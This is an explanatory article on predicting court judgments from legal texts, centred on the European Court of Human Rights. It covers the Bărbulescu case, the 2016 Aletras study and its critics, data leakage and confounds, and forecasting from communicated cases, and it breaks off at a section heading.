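# Predicting court judgments and precedents from legal texts: the results and the legal objections

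## How judgments are written and what it means to predict one

Legal judgment prediction means using a computer program to infer the outcome of a court case from a text about it. The outcome may be a win or loss for the claimant, the article of law that a state has violated, a criminal charge or the length of a prison term. The text usually comes from a judgment, which is a court's published written decision. Researchers collect thousands of judgments, train a program to link wording to outcomes, and then test it on other judgments. A related task is to predict which earlier cases a court will cite.

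In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of how courts will behave. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey of language models in legal work, traces the field back to him. In 1957 the political scientist Fred Kort gave numerical weights to the facts of US Supreme Court cases on the right to a lawyer and used those weights to calculate the results. In 1963 the lawyer Reed Lawlor argued that computers could analyse and predict judicial decisions.

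### One dispute, from complaint to judgment

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, lost his job on 1 August 2007. His employer had recorded his Yahoo Messenger conversations for nine days in July and confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his fiancée and his brother. The company's rules forbade personal use of its computers. He sued and lost, appealed and lost again, and then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. He argued mainly that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence, which Article 8 of the Convention covers. The court's *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) records most of this history.

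| Date | Document | Who wrote it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Notices to staff, message transcript, written replies | Employer and Bărbulescu | The parties, and any court where they file them |
| December 2007 and June 2008 | Judgments of two Bucharest courts | Romanian judges | The parties; public access to such judgments varies by country |
| 15 December 2008 | Application to Strasbourg | Bărbulescu's side | The Court and later the government; not in the Court's online database |
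| 18 December 2012 | Communicated case | The Strasbourg court | Anyone, online |
| After December 2012 | Written observations | Government and Bărbulescu's side | The Court and the parties; not in the online database |
| 12 January 2016 | Chamber judgment | Seven judges | Anyone, online |
| 5 September 2017 | Grand Chamber judgment | Seventeen judges | Anyone, online |

The European Court of Human Rights (2012) describes its online database, HUDOC, as free and as covering judgments, decisions and communicated cases. A communicated case is a summary of a pending application that the Court sends to the accused government with questions. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the Court communicates about 15 to 20 percent of applications, often years before it decides them. The Court's *Statement of Facts* for Bărbulescu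 came out three years before the first judgment. It gives the events "as submitted by the applicant" and ends with one question, whether the Romanian authorities had met their duty to protect his Article 8 right.

The information a person can give a prediction tool therefore depends on when they use it. Before applying, Bărbulescu had his own account and two Romanian judgments. The Court's English summary existed only once the case was well under way, though it might still have helped him decide whether to settle. Many other courts give outsiders less access to case documents. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, note that access to court records may require an in-person visit or a fee, or may extend only to the higher courts, although the US Supreme Court publishes most filings, including the parties' briefs.

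In 2016 the Chamber held by six votes to one that Romania had not violated Article 8. Bărbulescu asked for a referral to the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation. After a hearing, the Grand Chamber found a violation by eleven votes to six (European Court of Human Rights, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

### The parts of a judgment

Courts lay out their judgments differently, but the Swiss pattern is a fair guide. In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) describe four parts of a Swiss judgment. The introduction names the judges, the parties and the topic. The facts section tells what happened. The reasoning section (the Swiss call it the considerations) applies the law, citing statutes and earlier rulings. The ruling at the end lists the binding orders. A Strasbourg judgment has much the same parts but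 adds an account of the procedure at the front. Its facts section also sets out the relevant law, and judges who disagree may attach dissenting opinions.

Most prediction studies use only the facts section of a judgment. Niklaus and colleagues chose it because the facts come closest to a general description of the case, and because most of the work is done by the time the reasoning is written. Court clerks told them that the reasoning takes about 85 percent of drafting time and the facts about 10 percent, though the facts take 45 percent in criminal cases. But the clerks draft the two sections together, and Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that courts often word the facts to support the reasoning.

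The two sides in a case give different accounts of what happened, witnesses change theirs, and the trial court has to decide which version to accept. The court then leaves out whatever has no bearing on the legal rules it considers relevant. Medvedeva and McBride quote a description of the facts in judgments as "highly selective summaries of the original case record".

Bărbulescu's case shows how far two such summaries can differ. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2016) describes the events in eight paragraphs, and mentions a staff notice of 3 July 2007, which warned of monitoring, only in a quotation from the Bucharest court. The Grand Chamber described the same events in 22 paragraphs. It reproduced the notice and itself stated that the company's rules did not mention monitoring of employees' communications. The parties disputed whether Bărbulescu had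 received proper warning, but a program trained on facts sections would receive the Grand Chamber's sentence as a plain fact attached to the label "violation". One pair of judgments is not enough to show how much of the difference came from the outcome, since the Grand Chamber also had new submissions to draw on.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) isolated the tone and framing of the facts in lawsuits from twelve areas of law and tested whether these alone could predict the winner. On the scale used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every won case ranks above every lost one. Framing scored 0.66 to 0.72 where judges had written the facts after a trial, and 0.54 to 0.57 where the facts came from plaintiffs' complaints. Framing carried only a minority of the signal that a model could draw from the full text.

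### Precedent

In the reasoning section, a court relies on precedent, meaning earlier decisions that it follows, distinguishes or treats as authority. A precedent is binding if the court must apply it. In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, lower courts must apply the legal rulings of the courts above them. A court may consider a persuasive precedent but need not follow it. For example, the Romanian government cited France's Court of Cassation to the Strasbourg court as persuasive authority. The French court presumes that e-mails sent on an employer's equipment are professional unless the employee has marked them as private. The Strasbourg court does not treat its own past judgments as strictly binding either, but it departs from them only for good reason.

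A court follows a precedent when it applies the precedent's rule because the new case matches in the respects that matter. It distinguishes a precedent when it accepts the rule but points to a difference in the facts that puts the new case outside it. Bărbulescu relied on *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007) for the view that telephone calls and e-mails from work fall under Article 8. The government tried to distinguish *Copland* by arguing that the employer in that case had allowed personal use, while Bărbulescu's had banned it. Such distinctions are difficult for prediction tools to handle, because two cases may share nearly all their vocabulary but have different outcomes due to one fact.

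Courts also make law when they reject claims. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes law as developing by gradually narrowing what could count as a breach. On this view, rejected claims are informative as well as accepted ones.

### Three tasks under one name

Computer scientists often use "prediction" to mean assigning labels to texts, whether or not the event is in the future. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022) separated three tasks in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* to clear this up.

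**Outcome identification** means finding the outcome in a text that already states it. It is useful for legal statistics but does not involve prediction. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how often Dutch landlords who sued for eviction got it. They searched the closing part of 912 judgments for the Dutch words for "cancellation", "eviction" and "leave", and got 86 percent of the outcomes right. The search fails where a court writes that eviction is not necessary at this point, because the keyword appears even though the tenant stays. A trained classifier reached 92 percent on 350 test judgments.

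**Outcome categorisation** means sorting finished judgments by outcome, using their text with the statements of the outcome removed. In the Swiss study, for example, Niklaus and colleagues used models to classify about 85,000 Federal Supreme Court judgments as "approval" or "dismissal" from their facts sections. To get two labels, they counted partial approvals as approvals and dropped cases in which the court had approved one part of the main request and dismissed another.

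**Outcome forecasting** means predicting the outcome from material that existed before the court decided. Predicting the 2016 judgment in Bărbulescu's case from the 2012 summary of his complaint would be forecasting. The correct prediction was "no violation" for that judgment, but "violation" for the 2017 judgment, from the same summary. A study that trains on old judgments and tests on newer ones is not necessarily forecasting, as Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues point out, because the court still wrote the newer facts sections after reaching its decision. Forecasts are rare by this standard. Medvedeva and McBride found suitable data in only about 7 percent of the papers they surveyed.

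### Leakage and confounds

Leakage can raise a model's score without making it better at predicting judgments. It occurs when the input contains information about the outcome that would not be available before the decision. Leakage can be crude. A well-known 2017 study of the French Court of Cassation by Şulea and colleagues reported very high scores, and Niklaus and colleagues suspect leakage because the input was the entire case description. Leakage can also be subtle, as when a judge's choice of which facts to mention hints at the outcome.

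A confound is a feature that goes with the outcome in the data without being a legal reason for it. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave a program only the judges' surnames in Strasbourg cases, and it classified 65 percent of the cases correctly on average, although a judge's surname is not a legal reason to find a violation. One possible explanation is that the judge elected for the accused state normally sits on the case, so the names reveal the country, and some countries lose more often than others.

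The difference affects how the problem can be fixed. A list of judges may well be public before the decision, so a confound can remain in a forecast that uses only information available beforehand, and can even improve it. But that improvement is not evidence that the program has learned anything about the law.

### How a text classifier works

Nearly all of these systems learn from labelled examples. Researchers pair each text with its outcome, let the program adjust itself on most of the pairs (the training set), and test it on the rest (the test set). Labelling the outcomes also takes judgement. For example, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which deals with the UK Employment Tribunal, instructs annotators to label a claim "dismissed" after a full hearing as "failed on merits", whatever wording the tribunal used.

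The simplest classifiers work on n-grams, short runs of consecutive words. COHUBICOL's *Data-driven*, a glossary from a research project on law and computing, gives the example of a sentence beginning "By a decision of", which yields the two-word runs "By a", "a decision" and "decision of". The program turns each text into a long list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each n-gram. A linear model then computes

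score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and outputs "violation" if the score is above zero. Training consists of finding the weights w and the constant b. A support vector machine, the commonest linear model in the older studies, picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups of training cases. Such a model has no grasp of argument, but anyone can look up which phrases carry the most weight.

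BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, takes account of context. Its developers trained it on large amounts of general text by hiding words and having the model fill them in. Legal researchers then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on labelled judgments. The standard version accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the facts in French-language Swiss judgments average 850 tokens. Hierarchical versions process longer texts in chunks and combine the results.

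With the newest language models, researchers can write an instruction instead of training a model on labelled cases. A prompt in *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, tells the model to output 1 if the court fully or partially granted what the appellant wanted and 0 if it did not. Leakage can also occur here, because a model trained on much of the public web may already have processed the judgment.

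### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of cases that a program predicts correctly, and it means little without a baseline, the score of a trivial rule. For example, if claimants won 70 of 100 cases, a rule that always predicts a win would be 70 percent accurate without using the text of any case.

Macro-F1 exposes the trick. For each outcome, precision is the share of the program's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that the program finds. F1 combines them:

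F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "won", the rule has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.82. It never predicts "lost", so its F1 for that outcome is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.41. A program that correctly predicts 50 of the 70 wins and 20 of the 30 losses also has an accuracy of 70 percent, but its macro-F1 is about 0.67.

Outcomes in real courts are often more lopsided than this. In the German-language Swiss test set, always answering "dismissal" would be right 80 percent of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 45 percent. The best Swiss models in German and French have a macro-F1 of 68 to 70 percent, which should be compared with that 45 percent.

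People can also score below a baseline. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) paid 41 final-year students, most of them in law, to read the facts sections of Strasbourg cases on the right to a fair trial and say whether the Court had found a violation. The students were right 51 percent of the time. Because 60 percent of the cases they reviewed had ended in a violation, they would have been right more often by answering "violation" every time. If the facts sections contained clues to the outcome, the students could not use them.

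## The 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights and the dispute over what it showed

In October 2016, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues published *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, the study that drew wide attention to judgment prediction. They trained a program on the court's judgments and reported that it predicted the right outcome 79 percent of the time on average. Headlines such as Legal Futures' *The robot judge* followed, although Aletras told reporters that he did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. SCL (2016), the British Society for Computers and Law, thought the mainstream media had oversimplified the study. It also reported that lawyers were divided over the 79 percent figure, with cynics pointing out that a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time.

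### Data and model

Aletras and colleagues collected English-language judgments from HUDOC on three articles of the Convention. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial, and Article 8 covers private and family life, home and correspondence. For each article, they kept every case with the less common outcome and randomly selected an equal number with the more common one. This gave them 250 cases for Article 3, 80 for Article 6 and 254 for Article 8. Half of the 584 cases were violations, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

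The 2016 study used 80 cases for Article 6, a surprisingly small number given that applicants invoke this article more than any other. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, worked with 8,272 Article 6 cases decided up to 2022. Roughly 1,030 of these were non-violations, compared with 40 in the 2016 study. Seven more years of judgments can hardly explain the whole gap, and Aletras and colleagues say only that they used the cases they could collect automatically.

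They cut each judgment into sections by searching for the headings, and threw away the closing part in which the Court announces the outcome. Their input was the frequencies of the 2,000 commonest n-grams for each article, up to four words long. With 2,000 weights to set and only 80 cases, a linear model can easily fit its training data by accident. Partly for this reason, they also sorted the word runs into 30 groups, which they called topics. Two word runs, with frequencies u and v across the cases, count as similar if

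cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

is close to 1, which happens when they turn up in the same cases in similar proportions. A clustering algorithm used these similarities to put each word run into exactly one topic. "Prison", "detainee" and "overcrowding" ended up together, for example, as did "police officer" and "beaten".

Aletras and colleagues used a linear support vector machine as the classifier and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the cases into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test. They tuned the settings for each article on cases from a different article, which stopped them from choosing settings that happened to suit the test cases. But the split ignored dates, so the program could learn from later judgments and then "predict" earlier ones.

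### Accuracy by section

| Text given to the program | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Circumstances (what happened) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Relevant domestic and international law | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Whole facts section (the two rows above) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning section ("The law") | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
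| All sections | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Topics | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Topics and circumstances | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The 79 percent accuracy figure is an unweighted average across three articles, so the 80 cases under Article 6 count as much as the 254 under Article 8. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is 77.5 percent. Using topics alone gives the same weighted average, so adding the circumstances did not improve accuracy overall.

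The highest score in the table, 0.84, rests on the fewest cases. Its standard error is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 80) ≈ 0.041

and a 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 8 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 76 to 92 percent. Every other Article 6 score lies in that range except the one for the reasoning section, so the Article 6 column says little about which part of a judgment predicts best. For Articles 3 and 8 the margins are about 5 points.

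Aletras and colleagues concluded that the circumstances are the most informative part of a judgment. But the program did nearly as well with the procedure section, which they describe as giving only general details, such as the applicant's name or country of origin and the earlier proceedings. Across all 584 cases, the program got about 19 more right from the circumstances than from the procedure. Under Article 6, the difference was less than one case. Some of the procedure section's predictive value may be legitimate, because the section often mentions what the applicant alleged. But the program probably also learned which countries tend to lose, which is a confound.

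The balanced data also make the score look more useful than it would be at the Court. In the full data used by Steging and colleagues, 81.55 percent of cases ended in a violation, so always answering "violation" would beat 79 percent. If the 2016 program were right about 79 percent of both violations and non-violations, more than half of its "no violation" answers on that realistic mix would be wrong, because there are so many violations for it to misclassify. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) used a test set with a realistic mix and reached 68.83 percent, an average across articles weighted by number of judgments.

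Visentin, Nardotto and O'Sullivan (2019), in *Predicting judicial decisions*, reran the 2016 study's experiments with what they considered a more reliable statistical method, then improved the accuracy by combining several classifiers. *The Judge Variable* (2025), in its literature review, reports that critics found the sample too small and the results impossible to reproduce, and got lower accuracy from similar methods on more data. Steging and colleagues' results were not wildly different from those of the 2016 study, but they varied with the dataset. On cases up to 2017, their support vector machine scored 80 percent for Article 3, 81 for Article 6 and 71 for Article 8, which is better than the 2016 study for one article and worse for two. On a larger collection up to 2022, it scored 65, 77 and 68 percent.

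### The missing reasoning sections

The 62 percent score for the reasoning section matters most for legal theory, and it is surprisingly low. In that section the Court explains, often explicitly, why it is about to find a violation or not, so it should be the easiest part for a program to classify.

Aletras and colleagues report that many of their cases have no reasoning section: 162 under Article 3, 52 under Article 6 and 146 under Article 8. They write that this happens when the Court declares a case inadmissible, which they count as a non-violation. The numbers do not fit this explanation. They had balanced the data, so only 125 of the 250 Article 3 cases were non-violations, and at least 37 violation cases must also have lacked the section. The same subtraction gives at least 12 violation cases under Article 6 and 19 under Article 8. Inadmissibility cannot explain those 68 cases, because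 the Court does not find a violation of an article after rejecting the complaint about it as inadmissible. The paper also states that the Court had decided all of the cases on the merits, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. My best guess is that the heading search was faulty, but this cannot be confirmed from the published figures.

The missing sections were probably spread over both outcomes. If they had mostly been in non-violation cases, the program could have predicted the outcome from whether the section was missing. Suppose that all 125 Article 3 non-violations and 37 of the violations lacked the section. Predicting "no violation" when the section is missing and "violation" when it is present would then be right in 125 + 88 = 213 of the 250 cases, or 85 percent. A linear model can learn this rule, because an empty text has a zero for every word run and its score is just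 the constant b. The program scored only 56 percent.

The program scored 62 percent overall on the reasoning section, but it had no text from that section for 360 of the 584 cases. If it got half of those right by chance, it must have got about 77 percent of the other 224 right to reach its overall score. That would put the reasoning section level with the best features in the study and slightly ahead of the circumstances. This calculation rests on an assumption, because Aletras and colleagues do not report separate scores for cases with and without the text, but it is enough to show that the comparison between facts and law is unreliable. They do warn that the missing sections "seriously" weaken it.

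### Court-written facts as a substitute for filings

Aletras and colleagues had no access to applications or briefs, so they used the Court's account of the circumstances as a "(crude) proxy" for these documents. They acknowledge that the Court may have worded this account to suit the outcome it preferred, but give three reasons why the problem may be limited. The Court has little power to find facts for itself and usually adopts the version in the domestic judgments, which other judges have already checked. It also has to look impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out a crucial event. Finally, a "cursory examination" of many cases suggested to them that the parties rarely dispute the facts and instead disagree about their legal significance.

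These are reasonable arguments against outright distortion, but they do less to rule out selective emphasis, which can affect a program that counts words. The two Bărbulescu judgments, for example, drew on the same domestic judgments but gave the disputed staff notice very different prominence. Aletras and colleagues accept that indirect bias remains possible. They say the method could work on filings if the published text is similar enough to them, but their experiment does not test that similarity.

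### Legal realism and formalism

The paper also takes a position in an old argument about how judges decide. Legal formalists hold that the law generally determines the answer. In their view, judges apply a rule to the facts, and reason further from legal materials when the rule is not enough. Legal realists argue that rules often leave the answer open and that appellate judges respond mainly to the facts of the case. Aletras and colleagues treated the circumstances section of a judgment as a stand-in for non-legal facts and the reasoning section as one for law. Because the circumstances section predicted outcomes better, they saw "some support" for realism.

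"Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights" qualifies its support for legal realism, the view that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. It repeats that the "Circumstances" section of a judgment is not a neutral statement of the facts. It also points to a selection effect. Most applications never reach a judgment, and domestic courts have already dealt with those that do, so the remaining cases may be the ones that legal rules did not settle. Such a sample would make judges look more realist than they are. The paper also allows that a sophisticated formalist could explain the same results.

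Accurate predictions from the facts of a case do not favour legal realism over formalism, because both theories lead one to expect them. If a court always applied the rule that beating a detainee violates Article 3, only the facts would vary between cases. A program could then predict every outcome from the facts, even though the judges were following the rule exactly. To favour realism, a study would have to find legally irrelevant facts that affect outcomes.

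Several of the topics look like legal doctrine. Words about long prison sentences counted towards "no violation" of Article 3, and the Court usually rejects the argument that a long sentence is inhuman in itself. Words about social care and welfare counted towards "no violation" of Article 8, where the Court leaves states wide discretion. Words about the enforcement of domestic judgments counted towards "violation" of Article 6. Aletras and colleagues present these as well-established trends in the case law, a description that a formalist could accept.

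Other topics are less reassuring. One that was associated with "no violation" of Article 3 came from cases about killings, such as *Buldan v. Turkey* (2004). The main complaint in these cases fell under Article 2, the right to life, and the Court rarely examined Article 3 separately. The label "no violation" therefore reflects how the Court organised its judgment more than how anyone had been treated. The topic most strongly associated with violations of Article 3 includes "damage", "claimed", "suffered", "compensation" and "pecuniary". Some of these words may describe claims in the domestic courts, but the Court also uses them when it considers what to pay an applicant who has won. If they came from that discussion, the outcome had leaked into the training text. Medvedeva and colleagues later reported that this text still contained arguments referring to the outcome.

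### Pasquale and Cashwell's reply

The fullest legal criticism came from Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*. They object first that the Court released the circumstances section together with the decision, so the program was "predicting" one part of a document from another. They compare this to predicting whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at the time. They are also unpersuaded by the defence of using the section as a proxy for the parties' earlier accounts of the facts. They argue that a court that cannot admit to bias has a reason to hide it, and that the absence of dispute over the final text does not show what those earlier accounts said.

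This objection is correct, but it concerns the documents. It would not apply to a program that received only papers written before the decision, though such a program could have other faults. Steging and colleagues go further than Pasquale and Cashwell and class the 2016 study as outcome identification, because its input included parts of the judgment that nobody could have had in advance. That seems right for the runs that used the reasoning section, but the run on the circumstances alone is closer to outcome categorisation.

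Pasquale and Cashwell also object to the choice of cases. In 2015, according to the 2016 paper, the Court declared inadmissible or struck out about 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. Many of the rejected applications failed on procedural rules, for instance because the applicant had not first used the remedies available at home. The law decides such cases however compelling the facts are. Pasquale and Cashwell argue that leaving them out and then finding that facts matter more than law comes close to assuming the conclusion. They add that only about a third of the Court's decisions were available in English, and find it odd to exclude the rest when the method ignores what words mean.

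The Court does not publish its single-judge rejections, so any tool trained on HUDOC lacks these cases and cannot predict the most likely way for a new applicant to lose. Better modelling would not solve this, but the Court holds the files and could in principle supply the missing data.

Pasquale and Cashwell's third complaint is that word counts carry no legal meaning. The program groups words that occur together instead of grouping cases by principle, as a lawyer writing a treatise does. The topic that counted most towards a violation of Article 8 included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Its other words, such as "military" and "burial", suggest that it came from cases about deaths in military operations. But "son" would push any case towards "violation", including a dispute about contact between a father and his son. Aletras and colleagues themselves found that most errors involved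 cases whose wording resembled that of cases with the opposite outcome. Pasquale and Cashwell argue that relying on such a program would threaten due process, because people are entitled to have their cases heard on their own merits. They also fear that courts would use it to rank applications and that richer litigants would benefit most.

They go too far in suggesting that the 79 percent accuracy may be a coincidence, like the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine. They argue that enough measurements of the judges' shirt buttons could produce the same accuracy. Such measurements could certainly fit the training cases, but Aletras and colleagues scored the program on cases it had not trained on, where accidental patterns mostly disappear. Guessing on 584 balanced cases would rarely give an accuracy more than 4 points from 50 percent. The program had found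 real regularities, but a confound is also a real regularity, and cross-validation does not remove it.

The complaint about meaning applies to some programs more than others. In 2018 Pasquale and Cashwell cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had said two years earlier that machines were still far from reading a paragraph and answering any question about it. Language models now do this routinely. Word order and grammar affect their answers, though they made no difference to the 2016 classifier. The models may still rely on confounds, and a bare answer of "violation" is not a legal reason, even from a better model.

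### Holmes, Hart and the judge's own point of view

Pasquale and Cashwell make a more general complaint, that this kind of prediction is a "jurisprudence of behaviorism". Behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner studied an organism's stimuli and responses and treated the mind as a black box. A prediction program treats a court similarly, with briefs as input and rulings as output. That may be a reasonable way to forecast a storm, but judges have to explain their decisions, and others can question those explanations.

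Holmes had taken a similar view of courts in his 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*. He called prediction the object of legal study because people want to know when they risk coming up against the power of the courts, and it is a lawyer's business to find out. He described centuries of law reports as containing "the scattered prophecies of the past", a phrase that also describes a training set fairly well. To separate law from morality, he imagined a bad man who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid prison and damages, and so wants to know only what the courts are likely to do. Holmes said he meant nothing more by "law" than "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", a view that *The Descending Trail* (1997) calls his prediction theory of law.

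In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered the realists' prediction theory, on which "the law forbids this" means only "courts will probably punish this". If the theory were right, a judge who asks what the law is when deciding whether to punish someone would be asking "what am I going to do?", and a forecast of the judge's own behaviour cannot supply a reason for it. The legal philosopher John Finnis quotes Hart's alternative, in which the judge "takes the rule as his guide" and the breach as the reason for punishing. Hart called this the internal point of view, which means accepting a rule as a standard for one's own conduct and for criticising others, without necessarily thinking it morally good. An observer who records only what judges regularly do will miss it.

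According to *Hart's positivism*, a set of course notes by Green, realists reply that people are really interested in how judges will rule. For many people, that is true. A reliable forecast would have been useful to Bărbulescu when he was deciding whether to complain to Strasbourg, and Hart's argument gives no reason to withhold it from him. Even a Romanian judge might sensibly ask how Strasbourg would judge a ruling. But the Grand Chamber had no higher court to predict in 2017, and a program reporting an 80 percent chance of "no violation" would have given its judges no reason to find no violation.

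Hart's argument would therefore apply to any predictor, regardless of its accuracy or the documents it used, but only once a judge treated the forecast as a reason. It does not apply to a lawyer who uses the same program to advise a client. Aletras and colleagues had both uses in mind to some extent, since they proposed a tool to assist lawyers and judges and suggested that the Court might give priority to applications in which a violation seemed very likely. Hart's point does not directly rule out setting priorities this way, because choosing which application to consider first is different from deciding it.

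Legal change also causes trouble for any predictor, including one used by a lawyer. Steging and colleagues note that machine learning learns from past decisions, some of them wrong, while courts also make decisions to guide future cases. A court may abandon the pattern a program has learned, and may be right to do so. Both formations of the court that heard Bărbulescu's case had *Copland* available to them, but they reached opposite results.

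*Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* concludes that judges have to justify their decisions and so could not rely on a model that gives only a final prediction. A current language model can also produce a justification for its answer. A judge could read that justification as critically as a lawyer's brief and adopt it if it was sound, but the judge would then be relying on the argument, and its quality would not depend on the accuracy of the model's forecast.

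## Forecasting pending cases at the European Court of Human Rights

The 2016 study mixed judgments from all years and used input text that sometimes mentioned the result. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2019), at the University of Groningen, tried to avoid both problems in *Using machine learning to predict decisions*. They could not rerun the original experiment because they had no list of its cases. When they applied its methods to at least as many cases, they consistently got lower scores. They therefore downloaded the English judgments on HUDOC in September 2017 and trained a separate linear support vector machine for each of nine articles of the Convention.

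They left out the reasoning section entirely. That section can state the outcome, so a program that reads it may not need to predict anything. Partway through the reasoning in *Palau-Martinez v. France* (2003), for example, the Court remarks that it "has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14".

On balanced data, the programs were right 75 percent of the time on average. For the three articles in the 2016 study, they were right 77 percent of the time on more than three times as many cases, compared with 79 percent in the original. The scores for single articles are less reliable. Article 11, on freedom of assembly, shared the top score of 83 percent, but it had only 64 cases. For each article, Medvedeva and colleagues had tried 21,600 combinations of settings and sections, then reported the best combination's accuracy on the same cases they had used to choose it. With so few cases, the high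 score for Article 11 was probably partly due to luck. On 89 further violation cases, the same combination was right 66 percent of the time.

### Later years and judges' names

For Articles 3, 6 and 8, they also trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on later ones. Accuracy was 68 percent for 2014 and 2015, and 66 percent for 2016 and 2017. An equally large training set drawn from all years gave 76 percent, so training only on earlier judgments lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Studies that split their cases at random, as the 2016 study did, therefore overstate how well their programs would predict next year's cases.

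When they stopped the training data at 2005 and tested on 2016 and 2017, accuracy fell to 58 percent. Some of that drop came from having far fewer training cases. Accuracy was lowest for Article 8, at 46 percent, and they suggest the issues under this article had changed the most. But that test had only 56 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the result could be no different from guessing.

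The experiment with judges' surnames averaged 65 percent accuracy across articles and reached 73 percent for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. Chambers that included the Polish judge Lech Garlicki found no violation of that article in 38 of 44 cases, but under Article 14, on discrimination, they split 36 to 34. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the judges in the chamber influence the decision "to a large extent". The data cannot support this, because they record how the chamber decided, not how each judge voted. The names also show roughly when the Court heard the case and give a clue to the country.

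Apart from the surname experiment, these tests mainly used facts sections from finished judgments, even for the later years. The 2019 paper defended this by stating that the facts "remain unchanged several years before the final judgement", because the Court sends them to the government when it communicates a case. Two years later, Medvedeva and Wieling's group tested that claim.

### The same cases from two documents

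In the 2021 experiment, Medvedeva and colleagues matched communicated cases with their eventual results by application number. They then trained and tested the same kinds of program twice on the same cases, once with the facts section of the final text and once with the communicated case. A case counted as a violation if the Court found a breach of any article. Applications that the Court rejected as inadmissible on their merits counted as non-violations.

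The researchers trained each program on cases from earlier years and tested it on cases from a single later year. They removed older violation cases from the training sets until violations and non-violations were equal in number, but left the proportions in the test sets unchanged.

The communicated version also included the Court's questions to the government, which can be revealing. In a 2014 Hungarian case, the Court asked whether the applicants had suffered inhuman or degrading treatment "on account of their cramped prison conditions", wording that presupposes the conditions were cramped.

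The researchers used a support vector machine and two models based on BERT. LEGAL-BERT, which its developers trained on legal texts, takes the first 512 tokens of a document. H-BERT, a hierarchical version, takes up to 128 tokens from each of the first eight facts. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Input and program | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final facts, support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
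| Final facts, H-BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Final facts, LEGAL-BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Communicated case, support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Communicated case, H-BERT | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Communicated case, LEGAL-BERT | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every program did much better with the final facts than when forecasting. The two BERT models beat the support vector machine with the final facts but had no consistent advantage in forecasting. In 2020 the gap between the two tasks disappeared, because the scores on final facts fell sharply while the forecasts got only slightly worse.

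The forecasts look weaker still beside a trivial rule. The test sets allow a simple calculation of how often "violation" would have been the right answer:

| Year | Violations in the test set | Accuracy of always answering "violation" | Best forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 309 of 519 | 60% | 68% |
| 2019 | 311 of 540 | 58% | 67% |
| 2020 | 342 of 509 | 67% | 65% |

In 2019 the best program got about 50 more cases right than the rule would have. In 2020 it got slightly fewer right, though the difference is within the margin of error. This comparison puts the programs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because their balanced training sets did not show that violations are more common. The programs do better on macro-F1, where the best forecasts scored 0.65 for 2019 and 0.61 for 2020. The trivial rule scores 0.37 and 0.40, and a coin toss would score about 0.5 in either year, so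 the best forecasts do reflect some information about the outcome.

### Why the final facts were easier

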